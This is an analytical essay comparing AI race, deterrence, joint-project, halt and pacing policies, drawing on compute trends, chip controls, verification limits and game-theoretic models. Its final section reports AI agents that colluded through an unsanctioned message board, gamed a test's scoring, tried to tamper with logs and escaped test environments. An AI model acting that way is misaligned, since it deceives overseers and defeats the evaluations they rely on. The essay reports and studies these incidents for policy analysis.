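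*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) opposes a slowdown and praises President Trump's instinct that whoever wins AI wins. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed a slowdown in September, while the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for one.

Parrack and the advocates of racing disagree about whether AI research at full speed would be controllable during those 13 to 20 months, which can't be determined from the compute ratio. If it is, the United States ends up with a bigger lead and can slow down later, but if it isn't, the danger comes before the bigger lead does.

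Recent estimates of China's lag are a problem for both sides. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that China was about six months behind, and a year later Amodei still puts the gap at no more than 6 to 12 months. Parrack's figures imply that it should have grown by nearly 11 months in that time. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that either compute speeds up progress less than Parrack thinks or copying cancels the gain. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. If copying is the cause, racing would mostly give China better models to copy, and time spent on security would be worth more than time spent on speed.

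### Trading restrictions for a mutual slowdown

If only the United States slows down, China is free to continue. After the September calls, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to Beijing's fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. They think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

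Salib (2026), a law professor, proposes a way to bargain in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Salib argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. An equal slowdown would do that by preserving the distance between the two countries. Parrack's version of pacing would be worse for China, because deployment would continue and the United States would keep running about nine times as much AI. Amodei says a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily. Chinese leaders who believed the same about an American lead could hardly agree to make it permanent.

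Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to get a mutual deal. The obvious way is to restrict trade, especially in chips and the machines that make them. China will sign only if the deal is better for it than having no deal. At present, without a deal, it can close much of the gap by copying and build up its own chip industry. Tighter restrictions would make that alternative worse, so a promise to hold them back would make signing more attractive.

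Salib's bargain is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, in which Washington would seek Chinese cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay whatever China does, Beijing can't get them lifted by agreeing, and only new restrictions can serve as a threat. But if Washington trades the controls away, it gives up some of the compute advantage that gives it room to slow down. The bargain therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks a mutual slowdown is worth more than a lead.

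A threat to throttle could also provoke China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. China could see a large American lead as "a closing window", and a threat to increase that lead would give it more reason to act early.

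### Doubts about the danger and the companies

Bauschard's main complaint is that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be disastrous without showing how. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argues that a country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing or adoption, and that different countries may lead in each. In his view, a lead matters when the difference in ability changes what one side can do to the other. Amodei mentions AI-driven drones, and Bauschard replies that even with the best model, somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. He also finds it contradictory that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would remain an obedient weapon in Chinese hands.

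Amodei partly answers the contradiction, since he also warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that danger doesn't depend on AI being obedient. The rest of Bauschard's criticism still holds, and it affects the argument about pacing. If a short Chinese lead in models would not be decisive, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead, and Amodei's limit is too strict.

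Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for its own benefit, because it calls for regulation. The charge has some force, because established companies can afford evaluators and auditors more easily than newcomers can, and an exemption from competition law would let rivals agree on how fast to develop their products. But other parts of the November plan would be odd requests from a company seeking protection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei arguing that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits.

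Other critics think the companies are asking for too little control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. The company went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators whom a company invites in can report a broken promise but cannot punish it.

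In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. However, Leicht and Singer point out that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses to slow down. The companies also have no common definition of what they would be promising. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) observed in November that "no one knows what that means", and he expects governments to turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

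Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A government that wanted to win a race could support this part of the programme, since evaluators can check a company's controls while it develops AI at full speed.

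## Where the trend lines do limit the choice of policy

The compute projection is compatible with a race, a halt and most policies between them, but it makes some much harder to carry out than others. All these policies depend on chips that a government can count, withhold, share or destroy, or on a lead that rivals need time to close. The trends affect how long those conditions will last.

### A few owners and a few very large sites

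At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI also finds that companies need about two years to build a site that draws a gigawatt.

Advocates of opposite policies rely on AI compute being concentrated. Export controls can hold back a whole country because so few companies make the best chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Sabotage also depends on concentration because it requires targets that rivals can see and reach. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that this could change if frontier training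 no longer took many thousands of chips.

The cost of large data centres gives countries a reason to pool their money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Inspectors can also find these sites much more easily than a research team. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it. That is true of limits that rivals must trust one another to keep, but Amodei's waiting period would need only a domestic regulator for as long as the American lead lasted.

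Chip controls restrict training a model much more than running it afterward. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Running millions of copies still takes a lot of hardware. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that a shortage of compute mainly limits how widely China can use AI and how many approaches it can test. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of a rival's AI, but they cannot reliably keep a dangerous model out of use once it exists.

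Developers may also learn to train without concentrating their chips. Large companies could link their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres, though governments could still find sites of that size. Smaller groups are training models over the ordinary internet, which is harder to monitor. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up within the decade, because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

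A training run can break a compute cap without reaching the frontier. Training runs over the internet had already used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of MIRI's limit of 10^24. MIRI's draft also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At a third of peak speed, about 22 such clusters could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

Coordinating the clusters would waste some of their compute. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, splitting a run among eight groups of machines that rarely communicated reduced performance as much as cutting the compute 1.5-fold. If the loss kept growing in that way, matching a run on a single site would take about 45 clusters, with chips worth about $23 million in total.

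Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Watching traffic may not work well. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that in one training run over the internet, the machines synchronised only every 38 minutes, and that developers could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern.

| Policy | Use of concentration | If training spreads over many sites | If training needs far less compute |
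|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A few suppliers can deny chips to a country | Slightly weaker: the country can combine scattered chips but still has to get them | Weaker: older or smuggled chips may be enough |
| Sabotage | Rivals can see and hit a project | Weaker: there are more targets, and a run might survive losing one | Much weaker: there may be nothing visible to hit |
| Pooling | High costs give states a reason to share | Stronger: members can link sites they already own | Weaker as a way to save money, unchanged as a way to end a race |
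| Inspection | Inspectors can count chips in large buildings | Weaker: small clusters matter too | Fails once ordinary computers are enough |

Middle-sized countries have a reason to fund the research on distributed training that MIRI's draft would restrict. Governments that expect a halt may also spread their chips across more locations. Barnett warns that they could stockpile hardware to keep some of it unmonitored, which would make the halt harder to enforce.

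### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Suppose governments cap training at 10^24 FLOP and algorithms go on improving by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, the rate Aschenbrenner assumed. After four years, a run at the cap would achieve what once took a hundred times as much compute:

10^24 × 10^(0.5 × 4) = 10^26 FLOP

Recent estimates imply faster erosion. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model released from 2023 to 2025 used to reach a given score. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper and helped write the draft treaty, forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

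| Yearly gain from algorithms | What a 10^24 FLOP run equals after four years | Time for a 10^24 FLOP run to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (Aschenbrenner) | 10^26 FLOP | 5.4 years |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold (Ho) | 10^28 FLOP | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold (Scher) | 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP | 2.1 years |

The last column compares the cap with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Grok 4 took, starting from the methods of that time.

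The size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the limit must shrink by two-thirds each year to give the same assurance, so a limit of 16 H100s would drop to a single chip after two and a half years. A breakthrough could use up years of that margin at once. The Transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. Barnett therefore thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research like those in MIRI's draft. A government that rejects such limits should expect a compute cap to gain it a few years at most.

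The estimates may exaggerate how quickly a cap would fail, partly because some of the measured gain comes from training small models on the output of larger ones. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that this lets a small model approach the best existing model but not surpass it. Under a cap, there would be no new larger models to learn from.

Algorithms may improve partly because compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the steady growth of training runs may explain more of the apparent yearly progress than new inventions do. The usual model treats ability as the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing in that case, ability eventually stops rising at T².

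*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives a reason to doubt that progress would stop. Researchers may have invented methods that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. With fixed compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his February review without much growth in training compute.

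A compute cap would probably be better at delaying new abilities than at stopping existing ones from spreading. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports this, finding that the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by as much as 8,000-fold, while progress at the frontier came mainly from larger runs.

A lead based on chips has a similar weakness. If the United States has nine times China's compute and algorithms improve sixfold a year, China could match today's American training runs in about 15 months with its present hardware. At Aschenbrenner's slower rate, it would take nearly two years. The United States would also have advanced by then, so the gap could remain. Chip controls can therefore serve a policy that needs the United States to stay ahead, but not one that needs China never to reach a certain ability, because they only delay China.

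National compute totals can also mislead, because one developer with enough chips could match a frontier training run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China has enough chips to match leading American runs of about 100,000 processors, and possibly the next few increases in scale. If current trends continue, a single frontier run would need millions of processors by 2030.

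### What six months is worth

If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, a lead of t years is a gap of 10^(g × t) in effective compute. At one order of magnitude a year, a six-month lead is about a threefold gap. If an intelligence explosion compressed five orders of magnitude into a year, the same lead would be about a 300-fold gap.

By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a threefold gap is a tenth of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and a 300-fold gap is half of it. An ordinary lead also looks small on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where six months of progress at the recent pace is worth 7 points. Bogaart and colleagues compare a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Few governments would risk a war over a lead of that size. The conversion is much less certain for a 300-fold gap, because it extends the school-age comparison far beyond the models it came from.

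The 300-fold gap would also be temporary if the rival kept going. Suppose the leader enters a year-long explosion six months before its rival, both gain five orders in their explosions, and both otherwise grow by one order a year:

| Months since the leader's explosion began | Leader's gain (OOMs) | Rival's position on the same scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 3-fold |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 300-fold |
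| 12 | 5 | 2.5 | 300-fold |
| 18 | 5.5 | 5 | 3-fold |

The leader would have the full advantage for about six months, which is too short to build a new gigawatt data centre and probably too short to build the factories for Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors. It would have to rely on software, or use those months to stop the rival from continuing.

A leader would also give up more by being cautious before an explosion than during ordinary progress. If it waited six months before starting, it would lose its whole lead, which would be a threefold gap under ordinary progress but a 300-fold gap before an explosion. In both cases it would gain only six months of safety work. This is a reason to agree on limits with rivals beforehand, since neither side would want to give up so much alone.

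Deterrence also becomes harder, because at that speed the leader would gain another factor of 2.6 during each month its rivals spent deciding whether to act. Ho estimates the chance of that speed at about 15%, so policies that make sense only in that case depend on something unlikely but not negligible.

### If growth slows

Developers cannot keep expanding their compute at the current rate for many years without a change in the economy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and the world's total AI compute about threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the total for a few years as they take a larger share.

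After that, companies would have to more than double their spending on AI infrastructure every year to keep up fourfold growth. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, they would spend over $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output.

Building times are another limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about six months, but building a new chip factory takes four or five years. These delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

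Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. *From AGI to ASI* breaks yearly growth in effective compute into better hardware (1.5-fold), more spending (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold). Removing these one at a time changes how long it takes to gain five orders of magnitude:

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Years to gain five OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | About 11-fold | About 5 |
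| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5-fold | About 8 |
| Hardware alone | 1.5-fold | About 28 |

The second row would delay Aschenbrenner's date by a few years but would not change the dispute much. The third is close to the long timeline on which both his argument and Bensinger's are much weaker. It would happen only if algorithms stopped improving as well, so how far algorithmic progress depends on compute matters more here than the cost of data centres.

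A slowdown in compute growth would weaken the argument for a race, because a lead of months would be worth less and the deadline would be later. Supporters of a race could still reply that a government can pay for a cluster that investors won't fund. Public money would help if funding is the limit, but much less if the limit is the time it takes to build factories or power stations.

A shortage of advanced chips would hurt China more than the United States, because Huawei makes so few of them, while a shortage of electricity would hurt the United States more, because China builds power stations faster. If the largest training runs stopped growing, China would need fewer chips to match them, and export controls would protect less of the American lead.

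If rivals could catch up by copying, deterrence would lose some of its purpose. Middle-sized countries would also find it easier to reach the frontier alone, which would weaken the case for sharing costs. A joint project to end a race would still make sense if the race continued.

The main claim behind a halt, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, does not depend on when one arrives. If progress slowed, governments would have longer to negotiate a halt, but chips would keep spreading in the meantime. The argument for pacing would lose the urgency that comes from accelerating progress. The evidence of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face would still support it, because those models already exist and companies can run them without any further growth in compute.

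## The premises that separate the policies

Each of the five policies depends on several claims besides the compute projection, and many of those claims appear under more than one policy. The table lists what someone would have to believe to consider each policy the best choice. The joint-project column covers only the versions that aim to end a race, since a project that merely shares costs needs few of these premises.

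| Premise | Race | Deterrence | Joint project | Halt or cap | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Real, even against a nuclear power | Likely enough to frighten rivals | Real, so no state should hold it alone | Beside the point if AI defeats its makers too | A rival's lead would be dangerous |
| Risk of loss of control | Manageable with enough time | Very high if AI does all the research at full speed | High while rivals hurry | Unacceptable with present knowledge | High at the present speed, much lower with an extra year or two |
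| Whether a lead lowers that risk | Yes, if it is about two years | No, because it invites attack | Yes, if the project is ahead of everyone | Not enough, because the lead is too short | Yes, and the present lead is worth spending |
| Rival behaviour | China will race, and steal what it lacks | Rivals will attack before they submit | Rivals will join, or lack the chips to compete | Rivals can come to prefer a mutual stop | Rivals will stay months behind if chip controls hold |
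| Success of sabotage | Fails or comes too late | Works well enough to deter | Unlikely against a project that rivals belong to | Works as a last resort against cheats | Matters less than theft |
| Verification | Cannot prevent a breakout | Useful, and threats push states to accept it | Essential for keeping outsiders from building | Feasible while training needs many chips | Domestic checks are enough at first |
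| A rival's victory | Far worse than the extra risk of catastrophe | Bad enough to risk a conflict | Worse than shared control | No worse than one's own if AI is misaligned; delay is a small price | Bad enough to limit the delay to the length of the lead |

The speed of compute growth does not appear in any row. It matters only indirectly, by affecting how long inspections and chip controls would work.

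Some premises support several policies. If superintelligence shifted power only gradually, the arguments for a race, for deterrence and for a joint monopoly would be weaker, but the argument for a halt would weaken much less.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how much each premise matters. Suppose a government rates ruin, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of control, at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. It then needs five more numbers:

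- r, the chance of ruin if anyone wins a race to superintelligence
- p, its own chance of winning
- v, the value of a rival's victory
- h, the value of a halt that holds
- c, the chance that a halt holds

racing = (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)v)

halting = ch + (1 − c)(1 − r)v

The race ends in either ruin or victory for one side. If a halt collapses, the rival races on alone with the same chance of ruin, and wins if it avoids ruin.

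The value r = 0.15 comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for a state that races and bases it on surveys of AI researchers. The other starting values, p = 0.8, v = 0.3, h = 0.9 and c = 0.5, are only illustrations.

| Case | Racing | Halting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| The halt has a 90% chance of holding | 0.73 | 0.84 |
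| The risk of ruin is 50% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| The odds of winning are even | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| The risk of ruin is 30% and the halt has a 65% chance of holding | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Two people who share every value and every forecast of compute could therefore recommend opposite policies because one trusts inspectors and the other does not. Halting is better whenever

c > (1 − r)p(1 − v) / (h − (1 − r)v)

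With the starting values, halting is the better policy only if the halt has at least a 74% chance of holding. If c stays at 50%, halting becomes better once r rises above 37% or p falls below 54%.

The value of a rival's victory, v, matters less than the political argument about China suggests. Someone who considers that victory as bad as extinction (v = 0) needs a 76% chance that the halt will hold to favor a halt, compared with 70% for someone who considers it a serious setback (v = 0.6). The difference is small because a lower v increases both the value of winning and the advantage of a halt that holds over one that fails, and the two effects nearly cancel.

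This changes only at the extreme. Someone who agreed with Compton that accepting Nazi slavery was better than risking the end of humanity might put v at 0.95 and h at 0.98, and would then choose a halt with only a 20% chance of holding.

Pacing uses the racing formula with different numbers, because a country that slows down accepts a lower chance of winning (p) for a lower risk of ruin (r). At the starting values, cutting r by one percentage point makes up for losing nearly one and a half points of p. If a slowdown cut r from 15% to 10% and p from 80% to 75%, the slower pace would be worth 0.74, slightly more than racing at full speed. Amodei and his critics disagree about the premise that a slowdown would reduce the risk that much.

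Deterrence adds s, the chance that threats restrain both sides, and w, the chance that they fail and lead to a ruinous war:

deterrence = sh + (1 − s)(1 − w)(1 − r)(p + (1 − p)v)

Delaney gives about a 25% chance that threatened sabotage will slow AI by at least six months. If s is 0.25 and w is 0.1, deterrence is worth 0.72, about the same as racing. This estimate is generous to deterrence, since a six-month delay is worth much less than a lasting halt.

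The example treats the numbers as independent, although a government that put the risk of ruin at 50% would probably try harder to keep a halt going, which would raise c. It assumes that a failed halt always ends in the rival's victory, although a country might notice the cheating and resume its own work. It also ignores how a race could lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI abilities the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A race might also push states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Adding a 5% chance of ruinous war would reduce the value of racing from 0.73 to 0.69.

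Other omissions bias the formula toward the halt. It assumes that a halt that holds is perfectly safe, but *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. If that risk lowered h below about 0.78, racing would be better even if the halt had a 90% chance of holding.

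### Alignment difficulty and time

AI governance researchers have also compared broad strategies by asking how hard alignment will be and how soon AI will be able to replace a remote worker. They consider a national race, a global moratorium, and a more ordinary approach in which governments regulate developers, cooperate with one another and encourage technologies that defend against dangerous AI.

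The ordinary approach looks best if alignment is easy and there are decades to prepare, because regulators have time to learn and no single project holds all the power. If alignment is easy or moderately hard but powerful AI is less than about five years away, a national project becomes more attractive, because there is less time to build cooperation or prepare defences against misuse. If alignment is very hard and powerful AI is coming within ten years or so, a moratorium is best, since nobody would benefit from winning the race to build it. A moratorium also becomes more attractive if powerful AI is only a year or two away, even if alignment is fairly easy, because society would have almost no time to prepare for misuse or war.

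Forecasting a shorter timeline therefore strengthens the case for both a race and a moratorium, and weakens the case for the ordinary approach. The choice between a race and a moratorium then depends on how hard alignment is, as it does in the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Bensinger.

These rankings assume that the three strategies are all feasible and start out equally attractive. They also assume that the person choosing knows how hard alignment is, but critics object that nobody does. If misalignment would be far worse than a delay, even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium.

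The worked example allows a rough test of this objection. Suppose racing carries a 5% risk of ruin if alignment is easy and a 90% risk if it is hard. A halt with a 50% chance of holding is then the better choice if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 37%. If the halt has a 70% chance of holding, that threshold falls to 16%. The objection is therefore sound if governments can build a fairly reliable halt. If they cannot, defenders of the other strategies have a good reply: a careful country might give up its lead and then lack the defences it could have developed against a misaligned AI built by someone reckless.

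### MIRI's ratings of four scenarios

In their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures on four dangers. The futures are a halt to AI development, a US national project, a "light-touch" world in which companies carry on much as they do now, and deterrence through threatened sabotage. Barnett and Scher would prepare for a halt by first building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development worldwide.

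| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or other harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project scores well only on misuse, because a single guarded project can keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher partly concede the worry about tyranny by rating a halt "mid" for bad rule. They also doubt that the sabotage scenario would be stable, since each project's security would have to stop terrorists without shutting out rival states.

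The three "low" ratings for a halt apply to one that governments have set up and kept in place. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but that difficulty does not affect the ratings. Someone who thinks a halt has only an even chance of holding would need to average the halt's ratings with those for whatever would follow its collapse, possibly a secret race. The ratings also reflect MIRI's view that losing control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Aschenbrenner would probably rate the national project lower on that danger and the light-touch world higher on war.

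More useful for someone who doubts the ratings is an appendix in which Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that readers are most likely to dispute. They say their plans would change if these turned out to be substantially wrong:

- Governments can agree on a long halt and can enforce it.
- Other strategies carry major risks that are difficult to reduce.
- Superintelligence is possible, will probably arrive within years or decades, and will follow human-level AI in less than ten years.
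- Alignment is a hard technical problem.
- Defensive technology will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, especially with biological weapons.
- The US government will come to take AI seriously, and China will respond to American progress.
- A Chinese superintelligence and an American one would be about equally bad, because both would probably be misaligned.
- A decisive strategic advantage is possible but not easy to get.
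- The United States might seek such an advantage, and China might threaten war to prevent it.

Only the third item is about the projection. Aschenbrenner would accept it, and he disagrees with MIRI mainly about the items on alignment, enforcement and who wins.

Defensive technology has no row in the table of premises, but it affects most of the policies. If defences were good enough, many countries and companies could have powerful AI without disaster, and there would be much less reason to monopolise, sabotage or stop it. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences would be good enough, because releasing a virus seems easier than protecting everyone from it.

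### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask when a self-interested state would agree to a moratorium. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Pausing slows development but makes it completely safe, while racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

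The model has four possible worlds:

| World | What the leader does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Preemption | Races | Races |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to pause | Pauses if it expects the leader to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |

Trust is the same game as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In Subversion, the least familiar game, the leader is likely to win anyway and prefers to be careful, but the laggard sees the leader's caution as its best chance to overtake.

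Which world the two states are in depends on how high C is. Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85. The leader will join a mutual pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and will pause even if the laggard races if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's conditions are the same with P in place of 1 − P. B is the boost a state gets from racing against a rival that pauses. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A state therefore gains less by cutting corners when the outcome is more uncertain.

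With W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, and σ = 0.1, the lowest value of C at which each state would pause is:

| | Evenly matched | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leader joins a mutual pause | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader pauses alone | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Laggard joins a mutual pause | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Laggard pauses alone | 8.9 | 16.8 |

Evenly matched states both race if C is below 1.6, need to trust each other if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause above 8.9. When the leader has a 90% chance, both race if C is below 1.0. Between 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the laggard races, and above 3.7 both pause.

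When W is 1, C converts to the scale of the worked example as v = C/(1 + C). A v of 0.3 corresponds to a C of about 0.4, so two evenly matched governments with that view would race. They would consider a mutual pause only once v reached about 0.6, when they thought defeat was closer to victory than to catastrophe.

The thresholds fall if less is at stake. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the level of C at which evenly matched states can agree to pause, from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers that threshold by almost as much, and it also lowers the level at which a state would pause alone, from 8.9 to about 2.2. Evidence that superintelligence would not be decisive, or that nobody knows how to build it, would therefore help a moratorium even if it made no one more afraid of AI.

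In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is harder to persuade to halt, whereas under the simpler assumptions used earlier to compare racing with a mutual halt, it was the leader. The results differ because the simpler assumptions treat a halt as taking victory away from everyone, so the leader gives up the most. In the model, development continues slowly and safely and somebody still wins, so the leader keeps its advantage and the laggard gives up its chance to catch up. Salib's argument that China would refuse a deal that left it permanently in second place follows the same logic. An agreement that reassured both states would have to specify what happens when the halt ends.

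Roussel and colleagues infer from public statements, polls and new government institutions that officials have come to see a loss of control as more harmful, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than most people assume. This inference is the weakest part of the paper. Much of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium and produced some of the polling. Public alarm may raise C, but a government that also became more afraid of Chinese dominance might still prefer to race.

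They acknowledge that the model has only two players, who each choose once whether to race or pause. They expect that more players would make a moratorium harder. A third choice, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be close to pacing. They conjecture that this choice would be rational only in very specific circumstances.

### Evidence about loss of control

Of these premises, the risk of losing control is gaining new evidence fastest. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate in its offices for a total of six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

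In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had put in separate test environments, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

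The incident is strong evidence against the optimistic belief that separate agents will not cooperate against their developer's wishes unless told to. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were trying to get a good score and nothing in these findings suggests a plan to take power or permanently escape human control. Supporters of a halt can answer that a much more capable system pursuing a score with the same persistence could also be catastrophic, because it might treat the people running the test as obstacles. Supporters of pacing can answer that researchers now have a real failure to study. Both answers are reasonable, and this incident alone is not enough to choose between them.

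Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Many of them appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developer's control. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers find the causes of the worst ones. Those investigations would help to settle the premise, because a list of incidents does not show whether better training would prevent them.

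The companies' own assessments have become slightly less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models would take actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report covers a wider range of dangers, in three parts on misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, LessWrong, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low rather than very low, though the two reports define the risk somewhat differently.

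METR has reviewed these reports from outside, and it read an unredacted version of the early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

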